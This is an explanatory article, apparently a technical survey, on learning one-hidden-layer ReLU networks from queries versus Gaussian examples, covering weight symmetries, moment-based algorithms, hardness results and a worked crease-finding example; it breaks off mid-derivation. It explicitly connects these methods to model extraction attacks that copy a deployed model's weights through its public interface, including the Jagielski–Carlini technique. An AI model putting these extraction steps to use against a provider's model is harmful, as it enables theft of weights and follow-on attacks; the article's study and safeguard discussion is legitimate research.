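# Learning one-hidden-layer neural networks from queries: which classes are easy, and why

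## What does it mean to learn a network from queries?

Learning from queries is a problem in computational learning theory, which studies how much data and computing time a learning task needs. The learner cannot inspect the unknown function, but it can repeatedly choose an input and receive the function's output there. It must then write down a function that agrees, or nearly agrees, with the unknown one. For neural networks with one hidden layer, theorists now know a good deal about when this is possible and how long it takes. The problem also matters in practice, because customers who buy access to a company's model can send it inputs and read its outputs.

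### The network and its picture

A one-hidden-layer network takes a list x of d real numbers and computes

F(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x − b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x − b₂) + … + aₖσ(wₖ·x − bₖ).

Each of the k terms is a hidden unit, and k is the width of the network. Unit i forms a weighted sum wᵢ·x of the input's coordinates, subtracts a threshold bᵢ (the bias), passes the result through a fixed function σ (the activation), and multiplies the output by an outer weight aᵢ. Conventions for counting layers differ, so "two-layer" and "depth-two" often refer to this formula too. The usual activation is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), σ(t) = max(0, t), which is flat for negative t and has slope one for positive t.

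A ReLU unit i is off where wᵢ·x is below bᵢ and on where it is above. The boundary is a hyperplane, or a line in two dimensions. The k hyperplanes cut the input space into cells. No unit switches inside a cell, so F is linear there (throughout, "linear" allows an added constant), and its slope is the sum of aᵢwᵢ over the units that are on. When x crosses the hyperplane of unit i, F does not jump, but its slope changes by aᵢwᵢ. The graph of F therefore resembles a sheet of paper with k straight creases, each running all the way across. A point on a crease is a critical point, and a straight path meets at most k of them unless it runs along a crease.

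A small case from Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, makes this concrete. Take d = 2 and

F(x₁, x₂) = σ(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + σ(−x₁ − 1) + σ(−x₂ − 1) − 6.

The constant −6 also fits the general formula, since a unit whose inner weights are all zero has a constant output. The creases are the lines x₁ + x₂ = 2, x₁ = −1 and x₂ = −1. They divide the plane into seven cells, one of which is the triangle with corners (−1, −1), (3, −1) and (−1, 3). Inside the triangle all three units are off and F equals −6. Outside it at least one unit is on, and F is larger.

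### Queries, random examples and two kinds of success

In a value query, the learner chooses any x and receives F(x), with no noise. Other terms for this are membership query, label query and black-box access. The usual alternative is learning from random examples, where the learner receives pairs (x, F(x)) with x drawn from a fixed probability distribution. For ReLU networks, this distribution is usually the standard Gaussian, under which the coordinates of x are independent normal variables with mean zero and variance one.

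Success can mean two things. The weaker goal is a small average error. The learner must output a function F′ with

E[(F(x) − F′(x))²] ≤ ε,

where the average runs over Gaussian inputs x and ε is a tolerance fixed in advance. F′ may have other weights than F and a different number of units. It may also be badly wrong in places that Gaussian inputs rarely reach. Theorems about queries often keep this yardstick, although the learner no longer draws its inputs from the Gaussian; the distribution then serves only to measure the error.

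The stronger goal is exact recovery, which means finding a network equal to F at every input. No algorithm that makes a bounded number of queries can achieve this for all networks. Three ReLU units can form a function that is zero everywhere on the line except for an arbitrarily narrow spike. However many queries the learner makes, some spike fits between the queried points, so every answer is zero. Theorems on exact recovery therefore include an assumption that excludes such networks, usually that the weights are in general position, meaning that they avoid certain coincidences.

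Either goal is interesting only if the learner reaches it in reasonable time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if some fixed polynomial in the size of the problem bounds its running time. In the main theorem on ReLU networks, from *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021), this is a polynomial in the dimension d, the width k, the inverse error 1/ε, and bounds on the lengths of the weight vectors and on the biases. The running time also depends mildly on the probability of failure, since the algorithm makes random choices. An algorithm whose running time grows like 2ᵏ does not run in polynomial time, and it would take far too long at a width of a few hundred.

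How much data learning requires is a separate question from how long it takes. Servedio's (2025) survey, *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains this for yes-or-no functions. For any finite class of such functions, the number of random examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the size of the class. With that many examples, any function in the class that fits them all is probably close to the true one. But finding a function that fits may still require something close to an exhaustive search.

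### What the outputs cannot reveal

Even a learner that knows F completely cannot determine all of its weights, because different weights can give the same function, and no number of queries can tell such weights apart.

Reordering the units does not change the function, since a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Rescaling a unit does not change it either. For any positive c, σ(ct) = cσ(t), so we can multiply wᵢ and bᵢ by c and divide aᵢ by c. Rolnick and Kording (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, list these as the two obvious changes that leave the function of any ReLU network intact. Authors usually fix the scale by convention. Chen and colleagues make every outer weight +1 or −1, so that wᵢ determines the size of the unit. Zheng (2026), in *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs*, instead gives every wᵢ length one and multiplies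 aᵢ by the original length of wᵢ.

The remaining ambiguity is less obvious, and it comes from the identity

σ(t) − σ(−t) = t.

If t is positive, the left side is t − 0; if t is negative, it is 0 − (−t), which is again t. Now put t = w·x − b and rearrange:

σ(w·x − b) = σ(b − w·x) + (w·x − b).

The units on the left and right are active on opposite sides of the same hyperplane. They differ by a linear function, which has no crease. So from a crease we can find where a unit switches and, up to sign and scale, its weight vector, but not which side the unit is active on. That choice affects the output only through a linear term over the whole input space.

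Sometimes even this trace vanishes. In Ramakrishnan's example, turn all three units round. The linear terms that appear are x₁ + x₂ − 2, −x₁ − 1 and −x₂ − 1, and their sum is the constant −4. Hence

σ(2 − x₁ − x₂) + σ(x₁ + 1) + σ(x₂ + 1) − 10

is the same function as before. In this version all three units are on inside the triangle, and F is flat there only because their slopes cancel. A learner with unlimited queries could never find out whether the units inside the triangle are all on or all off.

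How common is this? Petzka, Trimmel and Sminchisescu (2020), in *Notes on the Symmetries of 2-Layer ReLU-Networks*, had already found that only degenerate networks allow anything beyond reordering and rescaling. Ramakrishnan's classification says what the exceptions are. Some are plain redundancies:

- a unit with outer weight zero, whose inner weights can be anything;
- two units whose weights and biases are the same up to a positive factor, which merge into one;
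- a unit with no inner weights, which is only a constant.

Apart from these, there are only reversals like the one above, in which the linear terms cancel. Ramakrishnan also gives a condition under which only order and scale remain free: no outer weight is zero, no two of the pairs (wᵢ, bᵢ) are proportional, and no sum of some of the vectors aᵢwᵢ, each taken with a plus or minus sign, equals zero. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution meet this condition with probability one.

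For a typical network, then, the complete function determines the active side of every unit, but only through the linear term, so examining a single crease will not reveal it. A learner that only needs to compute F can choose the sides arbitrarily and add the missing linear function, which by the same identity takes at most two extra ReLUs. *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2026) bases its algorithm on this. Since σ(t) = t/2 + |t|/2, subtracting the linear part of a network without biases leaves a weighted sum of absolute values |wᵢ·x|, which are the same for wᵢ and −wᵢ. The learner therefore looks for each direction only up to sign and outputs a linear function plus at most k absolute values.

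### Where the question comes from

Leslie Valiant's 1984 paper, which founded the modern theory of learning from random examples, also proposed letting the learner query inputs of its own choosing, as Servedio recounts. Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988) made queries a systematic subject of study. In that paper, the unknown is a set, and the learner uses a membership query to ask whether a particular element belongs to it. In one of Angluin's examples, the unknown set consists of all pairs of poker hands in which the first beats the second. The learner might ask about a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, and the answer would be no. The term "membership query" is still used for functions with numerical outputs, although "value query" describes the operation better.

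Queries can make learning much faster. Servedio's example is a function of n bits that depends on only k of them. According to the survey, no known method for learning it from random examples with an arbitrary distribution is faster than trying all of the roughly nᵏ possible sets of relevant bits. With queries, a binary search finds a relevant bit. The search starts from two inputs with different outputs. It copies the first, changes half of the bits where the two differ to match the second, and queries the result. The output must differ from that of one of the original two inputs, so the search repeats with the new input and that one. After about log₂ n queries, the two inputs differ in a single bit, and the function must depend on it.

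Membership queries can also be almost no help. Angluin considers sets that contain exactly one string of n bits. If an opponent answers "no" to every query, each answer rules out only one string, so in the worst case the learner needs 2ⁿ − 1 queries to identify the set. A function with a narrow spike poses the same obstacle in continuous form. Approximate learning is easy in Angluin's case, though, even from random examples, because either the special string is common enough to turn up in the sample or it is so rare that missing it adds little error. Whether queries make a class easy to learn therefore depends on the class and on whether the goal is exact or approximate learning. It was not obvious in advance whether queries would make neural networks easy to learn.

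Angluin also raised the concern that a program may find it hard to make up queries for a human expert. To query a doctor who reads X-rays for tumours, for example, it may need artificial X-rays with just the features it wants to ask about. This difficulty largely disappears when the queries go to a neural network behind a public interface, because the network returns an output for any list of numbers of the right length, whether or not the list resembles a real image.

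This is the setting of model extraction, which means copying a deployed model by sending it inputs and recording the outputs. Chen and colleagues cite such attacks as the reason for renewed interest in the problem. They warn that an attacker could use the copied weights to learn sensitive facts about the training data, or to construct inputs that make the model fail. They defend publishing a fast algorithm on the grounds that understanding why the task "can be easy for theorists is the first step towards building provable safeguards". One such safeguard might be to add noise to the outputs, if someone can prove that the right kind and amount makes the task hard. Another might be to limit how many queries each user can make, based on a proof that every learner needs at least a certain number.

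The theorem of Chen and colleagues gives a polynomial-time algorithm for learning any one-hidden-layer ReLU network from queries, including networks with biases and outer weights of either sign. There is no comparable result for learners who see only random Gaussian examples. According to Diakonikolas and colleagues, the best algorithms for networks with outer weights of both signs take time exponential in the width even without biases, and there are proofs of hardness for restricted kinds of learner and for slightly noisy labels. Polynomial-time algorithms for random examples appeared in October 2026, but only for networks with positive outer weights and no biases. The question was still open for mixed signs with no biases and no noise. A polynomial number of random examples is enough for a learner with unlimited computing time, so a shortage of data does not explain the difference. Both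 learners receive exact outputs of the same function, but only one chooses the inputs, and that seems to decide whether the task takes polynomial time.

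## How hard is the problem from random examples alone?

The difficulty depends first on the distribution of the inputs. Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* that if the inputs may follow any distribution, the task is NP-hard even with two hidden units, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. Theorists therefore concentrate on Gaussian inputs, where the difficulty depends mostly on whether the outer weights are all positive or have mixed signs.

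### What averages over Gaussian examples reveal

Most of the algorithms multiply each label by some function of the input and average the results over the sample. The most useful functions are the Hermite polynomials, one for each degree: H₁(t) = t, H₂(t) = t² − 1, H₃(t) = t³ − 3t, H₄(t) = t⁴ − 6t² + 3, and so on. They suit Gaussian inputs because the product of two different ones averages to zero.

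Take a network without biases, scale every wᵢ to length one, and let v be any vector of length one. Then

E[F(x)·Hₙ(v·x)] = cₙ·(a₁(w₁·v)ⁿ + … + aₖ(wₖ·v)ⁿ).

The constant cₙ depends only on the ReLU. It is 1/√(2π) for n = 2, nonzero for every other even n, and zero for odd n ≥ 3. The number wᵢ·v is the cosine of the angle between wᵢ and v. The learner can therefore use examples to estimate the left side, which is a weighted sum of powers of these cosines, the degree-n moment of F in the direction v.

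When n is even, every power on the right is nonnegative. If the outer weights are also positive, the sum is zero only when v is perpendicular to every weight vector, so no unit's contribution to these averages can be canceled by the others. If the outer weights have mixed signs, the terms can cancel.

### Positive outer weights

In 2020 Diakonikolas and colleagues gave the first algorithm whose running time is polynomial in d for any fixed number of positive units. Before that, none existed even for three. It needs only the moments of degree two, which fit together into one d-by-d matrix:

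A = E[F(x)(xxᵀ − I)] = (1/√(2π))·(a₁w₁w₁ᵀ + … + aₖwₖwₖᵀ),

where I is the identity matrix. The eigenvectors of A with nonzero eigenvalues span exactly the space that the weight vectors span. This space has at most k dimensions, and F depends only on the part of x that lies in it, so the problem shrinks from d dimensions to k. The learner then lays a fine grid over the small space, tries every choice of k grid points as weight vectors, and keeps the network with the smallest error on fresh examples. Since k vectors in k dimensions have k² coordinates, the total time is

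poly(d/ε) + (k/ε)^O(k²),

where poly stands for some polynomial and O(·) hides a constant factor. (These papers measure error relative to the size of F, which changes only the powers of ε.) The bound is polynomial in d only while k stays below roughly √(log d), which is less than 4 for a dimension of a million.

In practice the learner has only an estimate of A. Let r be the part of some wᵢ that lies outside the span of the estimate's top k eigenvectors. The other units can only increase rᵀAr, so if aᵢ and ‖r‖ were both large, rᵀAr would be large even though the estimate is small in that direction. Therefore aᵢ‖r‖² is at most proportional to the estimation error, and the parts of the weight vectors that the learner misses have little effect on the output. Earlier methods recovered the weights themselves, but they assumed that the weight vectors were linearly independent and slowed down as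 the vectors became nearly dependent. An algorithm that only has to predict F doesn't need this assumption.

The grid search is the expensive step, and higher moments can replace much of it. For any polynomial p whose terms all have degree D, the moments of degree 2D determine the sum of aᵢp(wᵢ)² over the units. With positive aᵢ, a sum near zero forces p to be near zero at every heavy weight vector. The learner can thus collect many equations that the unknown vectors nearly satisfy. *Small Covers for Near-Zero Sets of Polynomials and Learning Latent Variable Models* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2020) proves that a fairly short list of points comes close to every near-solution of such a system. The main term in the running time is (2kD/ε)^O(D²k^(1/D)), and the learner may choose D. If D is about log k, then k^(1/D) is a constant, and the total becomes

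poly(dk/ε) + (k/ε)^O(log² k).

This is quasi-polynomial, meaning that the exponent grows, but only like a power of a logarithm.

A different approach avoids looking for the weight vectors at all. *Implicit High-Order Moment Tensor Estimation and Learning Latent Variable Models* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2024) approximates F by a sum of Hermite polynomials up to some degree n. The moments of degree n form a tensor, an array with n indices and therefore dⁿ entries, which is far too many to write down. The method computes with it implicitly, through a sequence of small steps, and extends a technique that Li and Liu had invented for sorting data from a mixture of Gaussians into clusters. The cost is polynomial in d and k but exponential in n. Because a ReLU has a corner, polynomials approximate it slowly, and n must grow like a power of 1/ε. The running time is therefore

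poly(d, k)·2^poly(1/ε).

This is an improvement for wide networks and modest accuracy, but asking for a much smaller error soon makes it hopeless.

### The polynomial-time algorithms of October 2026

Two papers, one by Zheng and one by Diakonikolas and colleagues, then gave algorithms that run in time polynomial in d, k and 1/ε. Neither algorithm assumes anything about how the weight vectors are arranged. The algorithms follow a similar plan, and the steps below come from the Diakonikolas paper.

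The learner first subtracts the linear part of F, leaving only absolute values. The slope of the linear part is the average of the label times the input. The learner can also ignore any unit whose outer weight is below about √ε/k, since all such units together add at most about ε to the squared error.

The next task is to find rough directions. For an even number m, the moments of degree m + 2 form a tensor with m + 2 indices. Splitting such a tensor into the contributions of the separate units is hard in general. Instead, the learner picks a probe vector u and contracts the tensor with it, which means multiplying by the entries of u and summing over all but two of the indices. What remains is a matrix proportional to

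M(u) = a₁(w₁·u)ᵐw₁w₁ᵀ + … + aₖ(wₖ·u)ᵐwₖwₖᵀ.

This has the same form as A, except that each unit is now weighted by how closely it aligns with u, and the power m magnifies the differences. Suppose that 100 units have equal outer weights and that one unit's product with u is twice as large as any other's. With m = 10, its term is at least 1,024 times as large as any other term and more than ten times as large as the other 99 combined. The eigenvector of M(u) with the largest eigenvalue is then almost parallel to that unit's weight vector. Other units that nearly coincide with this one are not a problem, because they pull the eigenvector in the same direction, so the method does not require the units to be well separated.

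A random probe favours a given unit this strongly with probability at least one over a polynomial, so polynomially many probes are enough. Accuracy is harder to achieve, because a random vector u of length one in k dimensions typically has an inner product of about 1/√k with wᵢ, and m has to grow like log(k/ε). This makes the factor (wᵢ·u)ᵐ smaller than one over any polynomial, so a direct estimate would need more than polynomially many examples.

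Diakonikolas and colleagues avoid this problem with complex probes u = g + ih, where g and h are independent Gaussian vectors. To see why this helps, consider one kind of estimation error, which the contraction multiplies by the sum of the squares of the entries of u. For a real Gaussian vector, that sum is about d. For a complex one, the squares point in all directions of the complex plane and mostly cancel, so the sum has magnitude closer to √d. The advantage persists at higher degrees and, together with implicit computation of the tensor, reduces the complexity to a polynomial. This stage outputs a polynomially long list of vectors, most of which may be useless. For every unit that matters, some vector on the list lies within about eight degrees of the unit's direction, up to sign.

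To refine a rough direction v for a unit with weight vector w, the learner needs the part of w perpendicular to v. It discards examples at random, with higher probability when v·x is large, until the remaining inputs have little spread along v. After rescaling, the remaining examples come from another positive network with Gaussian inputs, in which every weight vector's component along v has shrunk by a chosen factor. The rescaled w is mostly the perpendicular part, so the learner can find that part's direction by running the rough search again. Moving v in that direction, or in the opposite one, reduces its angle to w by a constant factor.

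Refining produces many new candidates. To find the good ones, the learner estimates a moment of high even degree in the direction of each candidate v. For a suitable degree, about log(k/ε)/R², the moment is large enough to detect only if some weight vector lies within an angle of about R of v. Candidates that pass this test because of the same unit must lie close to one another, so the learner keeps one and drops its neighbours, which leaves at most k. Without this pruning, the list would grow by a polynomial factor in each of the roughly log(k/ε) rounds and end up larger than any polynomial.

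Once the directions are accurate enough, only the coefficients of the absolute values are unknown. The learner finds them by least-squares regression, a convex problem that standard methods solve quickly.

Zheng instead keeps the large tensors manageable by compressing them one index at a time. Each stage starts with at most k stored directions. Adding an index turns these into at most kd directions, and the algorithm keeps the k that account for most of the moment. The final network again has positive outer weights and at most k + min(k, d) units. Both algorithms work when the labels have random noise with mean zero. A version of Zheng's algorithm also allows labels whose average no positive network fits exactly. Its squared error, apart from the unavoidable noise and ε, is then at most about k³ times that of the best positive network, up to logarithmic factors.

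### Mixed signs and cancellation

Positivity enters at almost every step above, and a small example shows what goes wrong without it. *Efficiently Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks via Schur Polynomials* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2023) considers the function

F(x) = σ(u·x) + σ(v·x) − σ((u + v)·x),

where u and v have length one. If u·x and v·x have the same sign, F(x) is zero. If they have opposite signs, F(x) is the smaller of |u·x| and |v·x|. As u and v approach each other, the region where the signs differ narrows to a sliver and F tends to zero, while the three units stay as large as before. Large units can thus leave almost no trace in random examples.

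Algorithms for mixed signs are recent and slow. *Learning Narrow One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (Chen, Dou and colleagues, 2023) gave the first one that runs in time polynomial in d and 1/ε for every fixed k. That algorithm's running time is (d/ε) raised to the power k^O(log² k), which is enormous even for a handful of units. Later work reduced the time to (dk/ε)^O(k²), and the algorithm based on Schur polynomials achieves (dk/ε)^O(k). These bounds are for networks without biases.

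Can a better algorithm remove k from the exponent? Not if it uses only averages of the kind described so far. A correlational statistical query (CSQ) learner never sees individual examples. It names a function q of the input and a tolerance τ, and receives E[F(x)q(x)] with an error of at most τ. To produce such an answer from data takes about 1/τ² examples, so a demand for extremely small τ amounts to a demand for extremely many examples. The 2026 algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues fits this model. So does gradient descent on the squared error, as Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020), in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent*, explain. If the trained model computes h(x), the gradient is

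2E[h(x)∇h(x)] − 2E[F(x)∇h(x)].

The first term does not involve the labels, and the second is a list of correlational queries. This holds for any architecture, however large.

Lower bounds for CSQ learners come from large families of functions that are uncorrelated with each other. Suppose N functions each have average square one, and the product of any two averages to zero. These functions behave like perpendicular unit vectors, so if a query function q has average square at most one, its squared correlations with them add up to at most one. This means q can have a correlation above τ with at most 1/τ² of the N functions. If an opponent answers every query with zero, each answer rules out at most 1/τ² candidates, and the learner needs about Nτ² queries. Angluin's learner has the same problem when it searches for a single string and every answer is "no".

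Goel and colleagues build such a family out of small networks. Choose a set S of ℓ input coordinates. The network has one unit for each of the 2^ℓ patterns of signs on S, with outer weight +1 or −1 equal to the product of the signs in the pattern. Flipping the sign of a coordinate in S flips the sign of the output, and coordinates outside S have no effect. Given two different sets of the same size, some coordinate belongs to only one of them, so flipping its sign flips the sign of the product of the two outputs. Gaussian inputs are symmetric under this change, so the product averages to zero. There are about d^ℓ such sets, with ℓ = log₂ k, which gives a lower bound of d^Ω(log k), where Ω(·) means "at least a constant times".

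Goel and colleagues also trained a network of 1,280 ReLUs on 6,000 examples from a target in this family with 256 ReLUs and 14 inputs. Gradient descent drove the training error close to zero, but the error on new examples remained high. This agrees with the theorem, although one small case cannot show how the difficulty grows with d.

The 2020 paper of Diakonikolas and colleagues has a stronger bound, with k itself in the exponent. It starts from a function of two variables. Space an even number of ReLU directions evenly around a circle and give them alternating signs. With eight units this is

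|x₁| + |x₂| − (|x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|)/√2.

The function is not zero, since its value at (1, 0) is about −0.41. But its average and the matrix A are both zero, because the four positive units contribute exactly as much in every direction as the four negative ones. In general, with 2k units and k even, all moments of degree below k vanish. The next step is to hide this function in a random plane of the d-dimensional space. Two random planes are almost perpendicular when d is large. Since only moments of degree k and above remain, the correlation between two hidden copies is about the kth power of the small overlap between their planes.

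There is room for exponentially many such planes, so any CSQ learner that reaches a small constant error needs either a tolerance of d^−Ω(k) or a number of queries exponential in a power of d. The construction is impossible with positive outer weights, because the diagonal entries of A then add up to (a₁ + … + aₖ)/√(2π), which is zero only if F is zero. So for CSQ learners, the class with positive outer weights is easy, while the class that also allows negative ones requires k in the exponent.

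### Why the argument stops at correlations

This lower bound needs no unproved assumption, but it covers only one kind of learner. It does not cover stochastic gradient descent, which uses individual examples. Goel and colleagues note that stochastic gradient descent can in principle imitate any polynomial-time learner, so an unconditional lower bound for it would prove P ≠ NP.

An algorithm by Chen, Klivans and Meka also beats the CSQ bound in one respect. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) cites its running time as k^poly(k/ε)·poly(d), so the exponent of d does not grow with the width k. The lower bound rules this out for any CSQ learner, so the algorithm must use information in the labels that correlations don't capture. It is still too slow to be useful for wide networks or high accuracy.

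A general statistical query (SQ) learner may ask for the average of any function of the input and the label together, such as the fraction of examples whose label exceeds 3. The lower bound does not automatically extend to all such learners, because large families of uncorrelated functions give general SQ bounds for yes-or-no labels but not for real-valued ones. For example, the Hermite polynomials in many variables form a very large family of uncorrelated functions, yet SQ algorithms can learn them quickly.

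Vempala and Wilmes (2018), in *Gradient Descent for One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, identified a general obstacle. If any two functions in a finite class of N functions give different values at almost every input, then one exact example (x, F(x)) identifies F. The learner can number the functions in binary and use its first query to request the average, over examples, of the first digit of the matching function's number. Every example gives the same digit, so even a rough answer reveals it. Each further query gives another digit, so the learner knows F after about log₂ N queries.

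Chen and colleagues call this algorithm "cheating" in their 2022 paper. Finding the function that passes through an example may take exponential time, but SQ complexity depends only on the number of queries and their accuracy. The algorithm is therefore no use to a real learner, but its existence means that we can't prove such a class hard by counting queries.

The trick depends on exact labels, because a little noise hides the far decimal places that distinguish the functions. This is why many SQ lower bounds assume noise or restrict the queries. Vempala and Wilmes prove theirs for correlational queries, for queries that change only gradually with the label, and for labels with Gaussian noise. Goel and colleagues prove a bound against all SQ learners by letting the network set only the probability of a yes-or-no label. With two hidden layers, Chen and colleagues find hard networks that give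 the same output on a substantial share of inputs, which lets them prove a general SQ bound for exact labels.

### Hardness with slight noise

For one hidden layer, noise also opens the way to a result about every polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not it works through averages. Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024), in *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, assume that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. In this problem there is a secret direction w. Each example consists of a Gaussian input x and the number

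z = γ(w·x) + small noise, modulo 1,

so that only the fractional part survives. The factor γ is large, at least 2√d, and z therefore runs through its range many times as x moves along w. The task is merely to tell such pairs from pairs in which z is uniformly random and unrelated to x.

Confidence in the assumption comes from a problem about lattices, the regular grids of points formed by whole-number combinations of some basis vectors. A fast algorithm for continuous learning with errors would give a fast quantum algorithm for estimating the length of a lattice's shortest nonzero vector to within a polynomial factor. Cryptographers widely believe that no such quantum algorithm exists, and they base encryption schemes on that belief.

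The proof turns a learner for networks into a solver for this problem. Let φ be a triangle wave with period 1 and slope ±1 that ranges between −1/4 and 1/4. The solver replaces each z by φ(z). Because φ has period 1, φ(z) equals φ(γ(w·x)) up to a small error, even though z has lost its whole-number part. The error has an awkward distribution, so the solver masks it by adding somewhat larger Gaussian noise. An earlier proof by Song, Zadik and Bruna omitted this step, so it had to assume small noise that could be arbitrary, even adversarial.

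The examples now look like noisy values of a wave along the direction w, and a one-hidden-layer network can produce that wave. On the interval from −R to R, a sum of 4R + 2 ReLUs with different biases and mixed signs equals the triangle wave exactly. Gaussian inputs almost always fall in this interval if R is a little larger than γ√(log d), so a width that grows slightly faster than √(d log d) is enough.

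Finally, the solver gives the examples to the learner and checks its predictions on fresh data. The learner predicts better than a constant guess if z came from a secret direction, but no predictor can do so if z was random. A polynomial-time learner would therefore solve continuous learning with errors, even if its predictions were only slightly better than guessing the mean.

The noise can be smaller than one over any chosen polynomial in d. Li and colleagues extend the result to noise of size 2^(−d^η) for any η below 1/2, under a stronger assumption about lattices. They do not rule out an algorithm that works only when the noise is exponentially small or absent. Such an algorithm could plausibly exist, because lattice methods do learn a single cosine wave from exact or almost exact labels. These methods fail under very slight noise, and Li and colleagues doubt that they would have much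 practical value.

The lattice argument does not apply to networks without biases either. Without biases, F(cx) = cF(x) for every positive c, so F is linear along each ray from the origin and cannot oscillate along it. Diakonikolas and colleagues list the case of mixed signs, no biases and no noise as open. The CSQ bounds do apply here, since their hard networks have no biases and exact labels. A polynomial-time algorithm would therefore have to use more information from the labels than correlations. With queries, the algorithm of Chen, Klivans and Meka learns these networks in polynomial time.

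## How do queries reveal the hidden units of a typical ReLU network?

When a learner averages over random examples, the contributions of units with opposite signs can cancel. A learner with queries can avoid this by examining F close to a single crease. Only one unit switches there and the rest of the network is linear, so the change in slope across the crease depends on that unit alone. The learner needs to find a point on every crease, measure the slope of F on both sides, and subtract.

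### Restricting the network to a line

The learner picks a starting point u and a direction v and, to begin with, queries only inputs of the form u + tv. Along this line, F becomes a function of the single number t:

g(t) = F(u + tv) = a₁σ(w₁·u − b₁ + t(w₁·v)) + … + aₖσ(wₖ·u − bₖ + t(wₖ·v)).

The input to each ReLU changes at a constant rate as t grows, so unit i switches exactly once, at t = (bᵢ − wᵢ·u)/(wᵢ·v), unless wᵢ·v = 0. In that case its crease is parallel to the line, which almost never happens when the direction v is random. A single random line therefore almost always crosses all k creases, and the graph of g is a chain of at most k + 1 straight pieces. The values of t where two pieces meet are the breaks of g, and each gives a critical point of F.

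Take the network

F(x₁, x₂) = σ(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) − σ(3x₁ − x₂)

and the line of points (t, 0), on which g(t) = σ(t − 1) − σ(3t). Unit 1 is the one with weights (1, 2), and unit 2 has weights (3, −1) and outer weight −1.

| Range of t | Units that are on | g(t) | Gradient of F |
|---|---|---|---|
| t < 0 | none | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 0 < t < 1 | unit 2 | −3t | (−3, 1) |
| t > 1 | both | −2t − 1 | (−2, 3) |

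The gradient of F consists of its slopes in the directions of x₁ and x₂. The learner starts without any of this information, including the number of units.

### Finding the breaks

Two nearby queries give the slope and height of g, and so the formula of the piece they lie on. If two distant points give different formulas, there is a break between them, which the learner can find by binary search.

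Suppose the search starts with the interval from −3 to 4. The formula is 0 at the left end and −3t at the midpoint, 0.5. These differ, so the left half contains a break, and the learner keeps it. At the next midpoint, −1.25, the formula is 0 again, so the learner moves the left end there. Two more steps leave the interval from −0.375 to 0.0625. The learner can now compute the break exactly by extending the pieces at the two ends, whereas further halving would only approximate it. The lines y = 0 and y = −3t meet at t = 0, so the break is there.

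The learner searches again from 0.0625 and narrows the rest of the line to an interval from about 0.55 to 1.05. The lines y = −3t and y = −2t − 1 meet at t = 1, which is the second break. In a third search, the learner finds the same formula at both ends of the remaining part of the line, so it stops.

The final step is correct only if the interval contains a single break. Theorems usually assume a minimum distance between breaks, and the learner halves the interval until it is shorter than that distance. The theorems must also assume that no two pieces of g have the same formula. Otherwise g could have the same formula at both ends of an interval but bend in between, as with a narrow spike, and the search would miss the breaks.

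*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) avoids most of the halving by extending the linear pieces at the two ends of a long interval until they meet, then querying g at that point. If the interval contains a single break, the answer equals the height at which the pieces meet. If it doesn't, there must be several breaks, and the learner divides the interval. Finding each break then takes a constant number of queries, while plain halving needs about one step for each binary digit of precision.

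Jagielski and colleagues consider an accidental match unlikely, but it happens in the example. The pieces at −3 and 4 have the formulas 0 and −2t − 1, which meet at t = −0.5 and height 0. g(−0.5) is also 0, so the test reports a single break there, even though g is flat at that point. For a network with one output, this can happen when g bends in opposite directions at neighbouring breaks. Two further queries, just to the left and right of the reported break, would show that the slope doesn't change there.

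In all these searches, each query depends on the answers to earlier ones. Queries fixed in advance would not be enough, because a network can always have a narrow spike between them, as *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) proves. *Finite Samples for Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) shows that no finite list fixed in advance works even if we exclude networks with redundant units. It also shows that each of the remaining networks has a finite list of inputs that distinguishes it from all others of the same width. That list depends on the network, so the learner has to find the inputs as it goes.

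### From a break to a unit

The slope of g tells the learner how F changes along the line, but the weights of a unit also determine how F changes in other directions. The learner therefore needs the full gradient on each side of a break. This takes d + 1 queries: one at a point x, and one at each point reached by moving a small distance s along a coordinate. The slope in the direction of coordinate j is

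(F(x + seⱼ) − F(x))/s,

where eⱼ has a one in position j and zeros elsewhere. For most functions this would be an approximation, but F is linear within a cell, so the result is exact if all d + 1 points lie in the same cell.

In the example, F(0.5, 0) = −1.5. With s = 0.1, the other two answers are F(0.6, 0) = −1.8 and F(0.5, 0.1) = −1.4. The gradient is therefore (−3, 1), as in the table. A step of 0.5 in the second direction would cross the crease x₁ + 2x₂ = 1 and give a slope of 2 instead of 1.

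Now subtract the gradient to the left of each break from the gradient to its right:

- at t = 0, (−3, 1) − (0, 0) = (−3, 1);
- at t = 1, (−2, 3) − (−3, 1) = (1, 2).

The vector (1, 2) is unit 1's weight vector, and (−3, 1) is the negative of unit 2's. In general, if wᵢ·v is positive, unit i turns on as t increases and the difference is aᵢwᵢ. If wᵢ·v is negative, the unit turns off and the difference is −aᵢwᵢ. All other units, whatever their signs, contribute the same amount to both gradients and cancel in the difference.

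Subtracting the formulas with their constants also gives the bias. F equals −2x₁ + 3x₂ − 1 to the right of t = 1 and −3x₁ + x₂ to the left. The difference is x₁ + 2x₂ − 1, which is the input to unit 1. At t = 0 the difference is −3x₁ + x₂. Each crease is the set where the corresponding difference equals zero.

The remaining task is to find the outer weight. As before, we can scale each unit so that its outer weight is +1 or −1. When t passes the break of unit i, the slope of g changes by

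aᵢ|wᵢ·v|,

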